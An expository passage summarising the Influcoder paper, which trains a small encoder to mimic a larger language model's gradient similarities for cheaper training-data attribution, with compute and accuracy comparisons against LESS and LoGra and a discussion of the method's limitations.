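Preparing an encoder takes much less compute when it learns from gradients instead of fine-tuning results. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) train a small text encoder to reproduce the gradient cosines of a larger language model. With Qwen3-4B as the target, the encoder's total compute, including setup, fell below that of running LESS on a smaller model after about 7,100 examples, and below that of LoGra after 25,000. On the heterogeneous XSTest-response task with Pythia-1B, the encoder scored 0.646 and took about 6 minutes including setup, while LESS scored 0.659 and took 80 minutes. The same encoder without this training scored 0.544.

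Figures for these tasks vary between studies. Kachler and colleagues report 0.422 for Rep-Sim on the homogeneous version of that task, while Jiao and colleagues report 0.657 with the same language model.

Influcoder can be no more causal than the gradients it copies, and it may also copy their bias toward answers in the same format. Its accuracy drops markedly on kinds of data it wasn't trained on, and Kachler and colleagues recommend LESS or LoGra for text from arbitrary sources. They have not tested whether the encoder can adapt quickly to new data. If it can't, users will have to repeat the setup whenever their data changes.
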